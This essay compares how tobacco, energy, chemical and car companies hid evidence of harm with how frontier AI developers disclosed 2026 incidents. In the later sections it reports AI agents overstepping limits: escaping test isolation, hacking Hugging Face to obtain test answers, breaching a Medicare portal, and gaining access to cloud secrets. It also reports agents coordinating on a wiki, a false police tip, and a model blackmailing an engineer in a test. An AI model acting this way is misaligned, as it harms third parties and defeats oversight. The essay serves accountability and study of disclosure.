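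The oil companies also have political support that the tobacco industry lacked in 1999, when the federal government was suing it. The Trump administration backed Exxon and Suncor at the Supreme Court. *FTC Backs Oil Cos. Against DC Climate Deception Suit* (Lotshaw, 4 December 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had sided with four oil companies in a case brought by the District of Columbia, arguing that the disputed statements and omissions did not amount to deception. A few states have passed laws that shield companies from climate claims, and members of Congress have proposed a national version, according to *The Oil Industry Is Seeking Immunity* (2026), an opinion article in the Santa Barbara Independent.

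### The years between knowledge and consequence

The tables below use the earliest clear internal document for "knowledge" and the main official scientific finding for "public proof". These findings are the Surgeon General's reports of 1964 and 1988 for smoking, and the IPCC's 1995 announcement for climate.

**Tobacco**

| Harm | First internal knowledge | First public denial | Public proof | Legal consequence | Years from knowledge |
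|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 1953, Teague's review at Reynolds | 1954, Frank Statement | 1964 | 1998 settlement; 2006 fraud judgment | 11 to proof, 53 to judgment |
| Addiction to nicotine | 1963, Yeaman's memo at Brown & Williamson | by 1988, Tobacco Institute | 1988 | 2006 fraud judgment | 25 to proof, 43 to judgment |

**Energy**

| Company or industry | First internal knowledge | First public denial | Public proof | Legal consequence | Years from knowledge |
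|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon, later ExxonMobil | 1977, Black's briefing | by 1997, speech by Raymond | 1995 | won the 2019 investor case; other suits pending | 18 to proof, 49 so far without a judgment on public deception |
| Electric utilities | 1968, Hornig's warning | 1991, test advertising campaign | 1995 | no judgment on public deception | 27 to proof, 58 so far without a judgment |

The cigarette companies denied the harm for a decade before the Surgeon General's committee settled the question, and the evidence they withheld could have settled it sooner. Raymond gave his speech two years after the IPCC's announcement, when the science was already public. The doubts his company raised could still delay action, because voters and politicians had to decide whom to believe. The dates given for when the companies first knew are the earliest that surviving documents support, and new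 documents from the pending lawsuits could show that they knew earlier.

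## Is evidence of harm easier to hide when an industry has few firms?

The large cigarette companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, and none admitted it until Liggett did in 1997. This seems to contradict a well-known result in economics called unravelling. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers can't hide bad news about their products, even if no law requires them to disclose it. Those conditions often fail in practice, and only some of the failures are related to the number of firms.

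### How silence unravels

Suppose five companies sell heaters that work equally well but differ in how often they start fires. The expected damage is $0 per heater for the safest company and $100, $200, $300 and $400 for the others. Buyers know this range but not which company is which. They will pay $1,000 for a heater, minus the damage they expect.

If every company stays silent, buyers expect the average damage of $200 and pay $800 per heater. The safest company can do better by proving its record and charging $1,000, and the second safest can charge $900. Average damage among the three silent companies is now $300, so they get only $700 per heater. The third company's heaters are worth $800, so it discloses too. The average for the remaining two is $350, which lowers their price to $650, so the fourth company discloses to get $700. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers correctly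 infer $400 of damage from its silence.

The argument assumes that buyers are suspicious. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows one furnace with the lowest lifetime cost. A suspicious buyer would ask which comparisons the salesman left out. But buyers can ask only about evidence they know might exist. A smoker in 1963 had no idea that Brown & Williamson held research on nicotine, so he could infer nothing from its absence from the company's advertisements.

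For companies to disclose voluntarily, they must also be able to prove their claims cheaply and gain from doing so. Hotz and Xiao's *Strategic Information Disclosure* shows that a company with a good product may keep quiet even when disclosure is free. Better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, and the company may lose more from that than it gains from disclosing its good results.

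### Companies that have not looked

Unravelling also requires that every company has tested its product. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examine what happens when some have not. Suppose that five more companies enter the heater market without testing anything, and that their heaters also cause $200 of damage on average. The tested companies with results of $0, $100 and $200 disclose them. The silent group then consists of the five untested companies and the two worst tested ones, so buyers expect damage of

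(5 × 200 + 300 + 400) / 7 ≈ $243

and pay $757. The company with $300 of damage would get only $700 by telling the truth, so it stays silent. The two most dangerous products are now safely hidden among the untested ones. The untested companies lose $43 per heater because of this, but they can't easily prove that they don't know something.

A law that makes companies disclose whatever they know would expose the two worst heaters, but it would also remove the reason to test. Buyers would pay $800 for an untested heater, because they would know the company wasn't hiding a bad result. A company that tested its heaters would also get $800 on average, so it would gain nothing from testing. Without the law, a company that tests can hide a bad result and gets $843 on average, while one that doesn't test gets $757, so a test is worth $86 per heater. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps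 some value under the law because the company can adjust its price to the result, but that value is always lower than when disclosure is voluntary.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they find no simple way to tell which is better in a given case. Companies test more under voluntary disclosure, but they withhold bad results, so the extra testing does little to protect buyers from a product that might kill people.

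Some forms of liability can weaken a company's motive to hide bad results. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care in making the product pays nothing, so it still has the same reasons to hide a bad result. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. It therefore has reason to learn the risk, so that it can set the right price, and to warn customers who could avoid the harm. This works only if the company ends up paying. Decades later, a victim may be unable to show which product made him ill, or the company may have gone bankrupt.

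Like a disclosure law, liability for failing to disclose gives companies a reason not to study harm, because a company can't be guilty of hiding results it doesn't have. R.J. Reynolds may have reasoned this way when it closed its animal laboratory in 1970.

A government could require tests as well as disclosure, but such rules produce evidence only about the dangers that a regulator has already thought of. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could fully control testing, but regulators know too little to do that. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to use a heavier one or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous.

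### What the number of firms changes

A company can gain by exposing a danger in its whole industry if it persuades customers that its own version is safer. Let s be its share of the market. Suppose that its campaign frightens away a fraction d of all customers, including its own, and wins over a fraction g of the rivals' remaining customers. Its sales go from s to (1 − d)(s + g(1 − s)), so the campaign increases them if

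g > ds / ((1 − d)(1 − s))

If a company's campaign publicising evidence of harm shrinks the market by 9 per cent, a company with a 6 per cent share needs to win 0.6 per cent of its rivals' remaining customers to keep its sales unchanged. A company with a 30 per cent share needs to win 4.2 per cent, and one with a 60 per cent share needs almost 15 per cent. A monopolist has no rivals to win customers from. The calculation leaves out the cost of the campaign and the rivals' response, but it shows why small firms are the most likely to disclose the evidence.

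An agreement to stay silent about evidence of harm is more likely to last when fewer firms are involved. If each firm has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that none does is 66 per cent with four firms and 12 per cent with twenty.

### The cigarette companies frighten their own customers

The cigarette market of the 1950s is a good test of these ideas. In 1952 American Tobacco and Reynolds together had 59 per cent of the market, Liggett & Myers had 20, Philip Morris had 9, and Lorillard and Brown & Williamson had 6 each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index was therefore at least 2,290, well above today's threshold for a highly concentrated market and similar to the score for business use of AI models in 2025. If these ideas are right, the cigarette companies should have been able to keep quiet about cancer.

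The cigarette industry couldn't hide evidence of harm, according to *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985), a study by an FTC economist giving his own views. After the first major studies linking smoking to lung cancer, the smaller companies began to advertise their brands as protection. Lorillard showed on television the dark residue that smoke left on the filter of its new Kent brand. Philip Morris promised a cigarette that "Takes the Fear Out of Smoking". The two largest companies avoided such advertising, as the formula would predict.

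Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8 per cent in 1953 and 6.1 per cent in 1954. The cancer studies presumably caused some of the drop, but observers at the time blamed much of it on the advertisements. Brown & Williamson, which relied most on filter cigarettes and advertised them most aggressively, was the only one of the six companies whose sales grew in 1954. A later study that Calfee co-wrote, *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market*, found that this episode also lowered the companies' stock market value.

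Calfee credits the FTC with ending the fear advertising. In September 1954 it told the companies that it would no longer accept health claims without scientific proof, and a year later it published guides that barred references to the throat, the lungs or doctors. Sales recovered in 1955. But trade papers had noticed the frightening advertisements disappearing in the summer of 1954, before the FTC's first letter. By then most of the companies had published the Frank Statement together and set up their joint research committee. The companies had probably started to return to silence about health risks on their own, and the FTC then made that silence easier to maintain.

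The silence ended again in 1957, when new studies strengthened the case against smoking. *Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest* published measurements showing that many filter cigarettes gave smokers as much tar as unfiltered ones. Companies now had independent figures to advertise, and they competed to lower them. The sales-weighted average nicotine yield per cigarette fell by about a third, from 2.76 milligrams in 1957 to 1.82 in 1959. Calfee thinks tar fell roughly in proportion.

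The FTC then intervened again, telling the companies that it would treat any mention of low tar as a health claim, which they would have to support with proof of a benefit. Getting such proof would have required following smokers of the new cigarettes for many years. In February 1960 the FTC announced that the companies had agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine altogether. Brown & Williamson resisted before giving in, and observers expected the two largest companies to gain. *Reader's Digest* found almost no change in tar and nicotine between 1961 and 1963. When the FTC reversed its policy in 1966, Lorillard immediately left the industry's own advertising code, and American Tobacco soon followed.

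Calfee concludes that competition would have done more for smokers than the FTC's rules did. In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1997), he describes health advertising as a weapon of small companies against large ones. The case for competition is weaker than he suggests, because a lower tar reading from a machine does not mean less disease. According to the National Cancer Institute, companies could lower the readings by putting ventilation holes in the filter. Smokers can cover the holes or inhale more deeply. Calfee himself cites a study of cigarettes whose rated nicotine differed by up to sevenfold, in which the amount smokers took in differed by only 30 to 40 per cent. He argues that the reductions of the 1950s came from better filters and weaker tobacco, so smokers could not undo them as easily. Still, cigarette sales rose quickly while companies competed on tar, perhaps because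 the new figures reassured people who might otherwise have quit.

The advertisements exploited fears that published studies had already raised, because teaching the public about a new danger would have cost one company a lot and helped its competitors too. They also revealed nothing from the companies' own laboratories. Calfee notes that individual companies had long paid for research on smoking and health but kept it secret. Rivalry among six firms could make a published danger much better known, but it did not lead them to disclose their own research.

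### Two agreements among carmakers

Carmakers kept quiet about how clean their cars could be, which regulators need to know when they set limits. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since 1953, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The government had encouraged the companies to work together on smog. In 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging each other. Sharing can spread a good invention faster, but a company then gains little by inventing one first.

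Outside suppliers helped California overcome the carmakers' resistance to pollution controls. State law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two devices. The carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then fitted their own to the 1966 models. The four large carmakers could keep to a common position, but companies that wanted to sell pollution controls had a strong incentive to disprove it.

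The companies settled the federal case in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree forbade them to share confidential information about emissions technology or to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). No court decided whether the companies' agreement had delayed cleaner cars. Plaintiffs in later private suits conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to the 1973 ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

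The European case is clearer because the companies acknowledged their part in it. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They let each other know that none of them would clean the exhaust better than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's competition commissioner, said they had the technology to do better, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million in total. These were its first fines solely for agreeing to limit technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021).

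Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. According to Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021), it avoided a fine of about €727 million, more than either of the other groups had to pay. Such leniency gives a large company an incentive to come forward that the market does not. It only helps when companies have illegally agreed to stay silent, because a company that keeps its own secret has no partner to report.

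### Companies that hid harm alone

Many companies have faced accusations of hiding a danger without help from competitors. Polinsky and Shavell mention lawsuits against Merck over the painkiller Vioxx, Guidant over medical devices, and Ford over its cars.

The chemical company DuPont is a well-documented example. From 1951 it used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that barely breaks down in nature, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the young of rats that had swallowed the chemical. DuPont checked on its pregnant workers and found that two of seven babies had eye or facial defects. By 1984 it had also found PFOA in local tap water, but it did not tell the residents. The evidence began to come out after a farmer sued DuPont in 1999 over his dying cattle.

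In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the US Environmental Protection Agency's charges that it had illegally failed to report what it knew about PFOA. A scientific panel later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, but not birth defects. The market for PFOA was extremely concentrated, yet more sellers might not have helped the people of Parkersburg, because they weren't DuPont's customers and no rival had DuPont's medical records or water samples.

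Purdue Pharma sold its opioid painkiller OxyContin in a market with many competing drugs. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading marketing because its staff had told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Rivals had a motive to correct this, but one of them, Janssen, promoted its own fentanyl patch as less prone to abuse until the Food and Drug Administration warned it in 2004 that its evidence did not support the claim. As with low-tar cigarettes, competition led to another reassuring claim instead of a reliable warning.

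The Volkswagen case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that concentration explains concealment. Volkswagen sold little more than a tenth of the world's cars, yet between 2009 and 2015 it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. This was separate from the cartel, and the European Commission said in 2018 that it had no sign that the carmakers had coordinated such cheating. Any competitor could have bought a Volkswagen and measured its exhaust on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University took such measurements with portable equipment and found nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit.

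Volkswagen's competitors may have had little to gain from doing the same. Few customers choose a car based on its nitrogen oxide emissions, which mostly harm other people. Some rivals also had reason to avoid attention, since Daimler and Fiat Chrysler later paid to settle US claims about software in their own diesel vehicles.

### How much does concentration explain?

These cases are too few to measure the effect of concentration, and the sample is biased because it leaves out successful concealment. They do suggest that concentration matters most when a danger is already partly public and customers care about it. In that situation, small cigarette companies told smokers what the large ones preferred not to mention, which would have been less likely with fewer firms. Having few firms also made the two carmaker agreements easier to run. Concentration explains much less of what happened at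 DuPont, Purdue and Volkswagen.

Delay better explains some of those cases, and it works the same way in any market. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a payment of $1 billion in 30 years is equivalent to paying about $99 million today. The managers who would have to admit the harm now will probably have retired before anyone can prove it.

Concentration also affects control over research, though indirectly. Doubt about whether smoking causes cancer protects every cigarette company, so a company with 6 per cent of the market that alone funded research to raise such doubt would bear the whole cost and get about 6 per cent of the benefit. A few large companies can easily share the cost, as the tobacco companies did through their joint council. In a market of a hundred small firms, most would leave others to pay.

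The strongest common factor in the single-company cases is that outsiders lacked the data or did not think to collect it. More competitors can help only if they can test each other's products and would benefit from publishing the results. If DuPont had been five companies, each with its own plant and medical files, residents near each plant would still have needed someone to test their water.

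## Have frontier AI developers concealed evidence of harm?

Like DuPont, frontier AI developers hold most of the evidence about what their products do. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An outsider who hears of such a case months later can't tell whether the developer hid it, because four kinds of conduct can keep the public uninformed: not looking for harm, finding it but not publishing it, publishing it late, and publicly denying what the developer's own staff know.

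A developer that doesn't look for evidence of harm has none to conceal, although it may avoid looking for that reason. Denial is the most serious of the four because the company makes a statement it knows is false. Denial was central to the fraud judgment against the cigarette companies.

Dates help distinguish failing to look for harm from concealing it. The time between an incident and the developer's discovery of it shows how well the developer was looking. The time between that discovery and telling the people affected, and later the public, shows how long the developer kept the information to itself.

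### How the incidents came out

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the safeguards that limit such attacks and had tried to keep the models off the internet. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models exploited an unknown flaw in software on its network and got online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

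Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered the break-out on its own network on 19 July. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials, it realised that its own models had carried out the attack. It said so publicly on 21 July.

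The agents had entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own models were responsible and another day to tell the public. OpenAI wrote that its security team had found the activity internally, while California alleges that the company learned of it from Hugging Face. According to Willison's timeline, both accounts are partly right, because OpenAI found the damage to its own network but learned from Hugging Face where the agents had gone.

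OpenAI could have discovered the problem sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents using an improvised message board, but they let the test continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the board and going online without permission. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. OpenAI failed to look for problems, or to act on what staff saw, and much of the evidence for this comes from its own report.

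The Australian case involved a longer delay. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, according to parliamentary documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported that the agent had retrieved non-public files but that, according to the government, it had not accessed any personal information.

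OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. The public learned of it 14 days later, 97 days after the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports Albanese's count of 84 days between the breach and the email. That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email; using either time zone for both gives 83 days.

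In a third case, OpenAI's agents exchanged tips on DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developers. The site's moderators started deleting the agents' pages in June. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers also found that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. This suggests that someone at the company knew about the posts before the report came out, though the evidence is circumstantial.

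Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also reported that a model had hacked an outside system. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counted five disclosed cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August.

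In October, the press reported that an Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that another had bypassed a paywall to get Georgia vote counts. Both reports appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which several campaign groups filed against five developers.

| Developer and incident | Date of event | Developer learned | Developer told those affected | Who told the public, and when | Days from event to public |
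|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | – | – | Anthropic, 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| OpenAI: DSEwiki | June or earlier | apparently before 4 September | – | outside researchers, 4 September | at least 66 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 97 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, that its own models were responsible | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5; 10 |
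| OpenAI: four accounts on other services | 9 to 13 July | by 28 July | – | OpenAI, 28 July | 15 to 19 |
| Meta: outside system | – | – | – | Meta, by 26 August | – |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot reached during training | 20 September | same day | – | OpenAI, by 25 September | at most 5 |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | – | – | – | press citing officials, by 12 October | – |
| Anthropic: Georgia vote counts | – | – | – | press, by 25 October | – |
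| OpenAI: more than 50 further cases (alleged) | – | before 16 November | some | California, 16 November, number only | – |

A dash means the reports cited here give no date. They also give no dated incidents at Google or xAI, but this is not evidence that there were none.

Anthropic's first breach took about as long to become public as the Medicare breach. If Anthropic discovered the breach in April, it kept quiet for three months. If it discovered the breach in late July, it disclosed promptly but had been slow to look. Without the discovery date, nobody can fairly call Anthropic more or less open than OpenAI in this respect.

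OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after learning of it, when the victim had already announced the attack. But it took at least 29 days to email Australia about the Medicare breach, which Australia did not know about. The company says that it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a small website's summary of press reports and OpenAI's statement. That explanation is plausible for one minor case among billions of runs. But the portal still had the flaw that the agent had used, which was as good a reason to warn the agency immediately as it was to keep the details from the public.

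The Australian government was responsible for most of the last 14 days of delay. Its staff checked the inbox once a day, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the email for nine days. However, OpenAI also left the case out of the first six reports it published under a new disclosure framework on 16 September. The framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware.

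### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents during testing, but made only 27 of them public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The allegation is less damning than it first appears, because a loss of control need not involve a successful attack. An agent that goes online without permission might count even if it does nothing there. According to Inc. Russia's account of the complaint, OpenAI had also notified dozens of organisations privately, though most of those cases never became public. For those cases, the charge is that OpenAI didn't disclose the incidents publicly, not that it failed to tell the victims.

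OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, and notified affected organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He also objected that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. His quoted statement doesn't address the figure of 80.

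Counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare companies. If N is the number of incidents, l the share that a developer finds and p the share of those that it publishes, then the public hears of

N × l × p

Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents. One finds 80 and publishes 40, while the other finds 10 and publishes all of them. The second appears safer and can truthfully say that it has withheld nothing, yet the public knows about four times as many of the first developer's incidents. For OpenAI, California's figures suggest that the share of found incidents it published (p) is at most 0.34, but nobody outside the company knows how many incidents occurred (N) or what share of them it found (l). For the other developers, all three are unknown.

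Independent tests can show whether a developer's low incident count is believable. Cross reports that in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. At that rate, a developer would have a 1.4 per cent chance of completing 50 similar runs without an incident. Real tests differ, and better isolation could lower the rate a lot. Even so, a developer that runs thousands of such tests and reports no incidents should have to explain how it checked for them.

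The result also depends on what counts as an incident. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may be harmless, and the total could include many steps of the same attack. A company that counts each attack once will report far fewer incidents than one that counts each action an agent takes.

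The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges something close to denial, that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing those signs matters. If the people who gave the assurances knew about the escapes, they knowingly made false statements, as the cigarette companies did. If they didn't know, the oversight was bad and the assurances were careless. OpenAI's own report shows that some staff saw warning signs, but not that those signs reached anyone who spoke for the company.

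Florida separately accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. No court has ruled on either state's allegations.

### What the developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares how much 13 AI companies disclose. The researchers gave each company one point for each indicator it satisfied, out of 100. The indicators cover how a company built its model, what the model can do and what risks it has, and how people use it after release.

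| Developer | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 58 | 40 |

The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the researchers added harder indicators and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But all four frontier developers that appear in both years also scored lower. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible, though IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and has fewer commercial secrets to protect.

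A low score on the index doesn't prove that a company has concealed harm, because many indicators concern training data and computing power, which companies may keep secret from competitors or copyright lawyers. The index also can't detect a false answer to a question about harm. Low scores mainly show that customers haven't penalized silence enough to make companies disclose more.

Developers have sometimes released a model before publishing its system card, the report on its tests and known risks. In 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its card. OpenAI had a similar gap for Deep Research, its research agent, and xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. Anthropic has generally published its cards on the day of release. Such delays are easy to measure because product launches are public, unlike a break-in during a private test.

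OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to limit their independent review of the Hugging Face attack to 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune. That period excludes the alert of 27 June and a second break-in on 19 July, when agents got administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI described both events in its report, so it didn't hide them, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of them.

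### Employees and researchers

Evidence can also stay private because the people who know about it can't speak. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement forbade them to mention that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares away.

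Within a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Anthropic had also used such terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Many companies use agreements like these, which are not in themselves evidence of harm. OpenAI's were unusually powerful because employees could lose shares they had already earned, which could be most of their wealth. According to NPR, California now alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, but the claim is untested.

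The dispute about OpenAI's economic research is closer to the tobacco cases. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four unnamed people, that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harm. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, had told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that its economists did rigorous work, including on the disruption AI might cause.

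Both accounts could be true, because a team can do honest work on the subjects it is allowed to publish. No one outside OpenAI has seen a finished study that the company suppressed. Outside economists can study job losses from payroll data, so OpenAI couldn't keep a large effect secret for long. But only OpenAI can see in detail which tasks people hand over to ChatGPT, and that might give an earlier warning of job losses.

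Meta has faced a more specific accusation of suppressing research, but the research was on social media rather than AI. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings about a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the research and concealed the result, and one employee compared this to a cigarette company keeping quiet about its findings. Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed.

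Developers may also influence research done by others. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. They argue that such funding can improve a company's image, steer scientists towards convenient questions and help it find sympathetic academics.

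The comparison with tobacco shows that the companies have the means to influence research, but not that they have used it to hide harm. Computer scientists need expensive computers, so they would take industry money even if no company wanted to influence them. The tobacco council paid for research that drew attention away from cigarettes, whereas Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose safety fund pays outsiders to look for dangers in AI models. The fund began with just over $10 million, a tiny sum for these companies, and could still direct attention towards some dangers and away from others.

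### Are they like the cigarette companies?

In November 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI companies had to talk about the risks, or they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet.

So far, tobacco and AI companies differ most in what they tell the public. The Frank Statement assured smokers that cigarettes were not injurious to health, whereas AI executives have said their technology might kill everyone. In their complaint, the campaign groups quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

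The developers have also published unflattering details about particular models. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs of one contrived test. OpenAI said in its report on the Hugging Face attack that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws. It called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). By contrast, R.J. Reynolds never published Teague's review of the evidence on lung cancer.

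Critics reply that warnings can be good for business. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom as another form of hype, because they imply that AI is very powerful. Some warnings also protect companies legally. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, which makes it harder for investors to complain later that the company hid the risk.

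General warnings about AI also don't replace disclosure of specific incidents. On 23 September, Altman and other chief executives urged the United Nations to regulate AI. OpenAI had known for six weeks that its agent had broken into an Australian government portal in June, but the speeches described future dangers vividly without telling listeners about the break-in. The public learned of it from Albanese within a day of the speeches.

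Developers have a mixed record of disclosing embarrassing failures. If their warnings were only marketing, one would expect them to talk about their models' power and keep quiet about such failures. Outsiders were the first to tell the public about the Hugging Face, DSEwiki and Medicare incidents. But Anthropic disclosed its three breaches itself, and OpenAI disclosed the four compromised accounts and the September escape to an outside chatbot. The escape was especially embarrassing because it came after OpenAI had tightened its security and the training run continued for two hours after the company detected the problem, according to California's complaint.

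The delays, of up to four months, are also much shorter than the decades-long delays in the tobacco cases. But this comparison is biased toward short delays because the table can include only incidents that have become public. If a developer hid a breach in 2026 and it came to light in 2040, the delay would be 14 years, but the table could not include it yet. A similar table of the tobacco industry's secrets drawn up in 1955 would also have looked reassuring, because it would have left out those that emerged decades later.

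The known harm is also small. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and the Australian portal held mostly aggregate statistics. Tobacco executives, by contrast, were denying evidence about a product that was already killing large numbers of people. There is also no evidence that the AI developers agreed to stay silent, whereas the cigarette companies jointly denied the link with cancer. The current evidence shows some failures to look for harm, one case that OpenAI admits it did not publish, and at least one unjustified delay. It doesn't show that a frontier AI developer publicly denied harm that its leaders knew about.

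### Which internal records would settle it?

The most useful record would be a complete list of each company's incidents, showing when each one happened, when an employee first noticed it, how serious staff thought it was, and when the company told anyone outside the company. California could use OpenAI's list to check whether the unpublished cases were really less serious than the 27 that OpenAI made public. Anthropic's list would show whether it learned of its first breach in April or in July. Meta's would supply the missing dates for the case it reported, and lists from Google and xAI would show whether they had any incidents to report.

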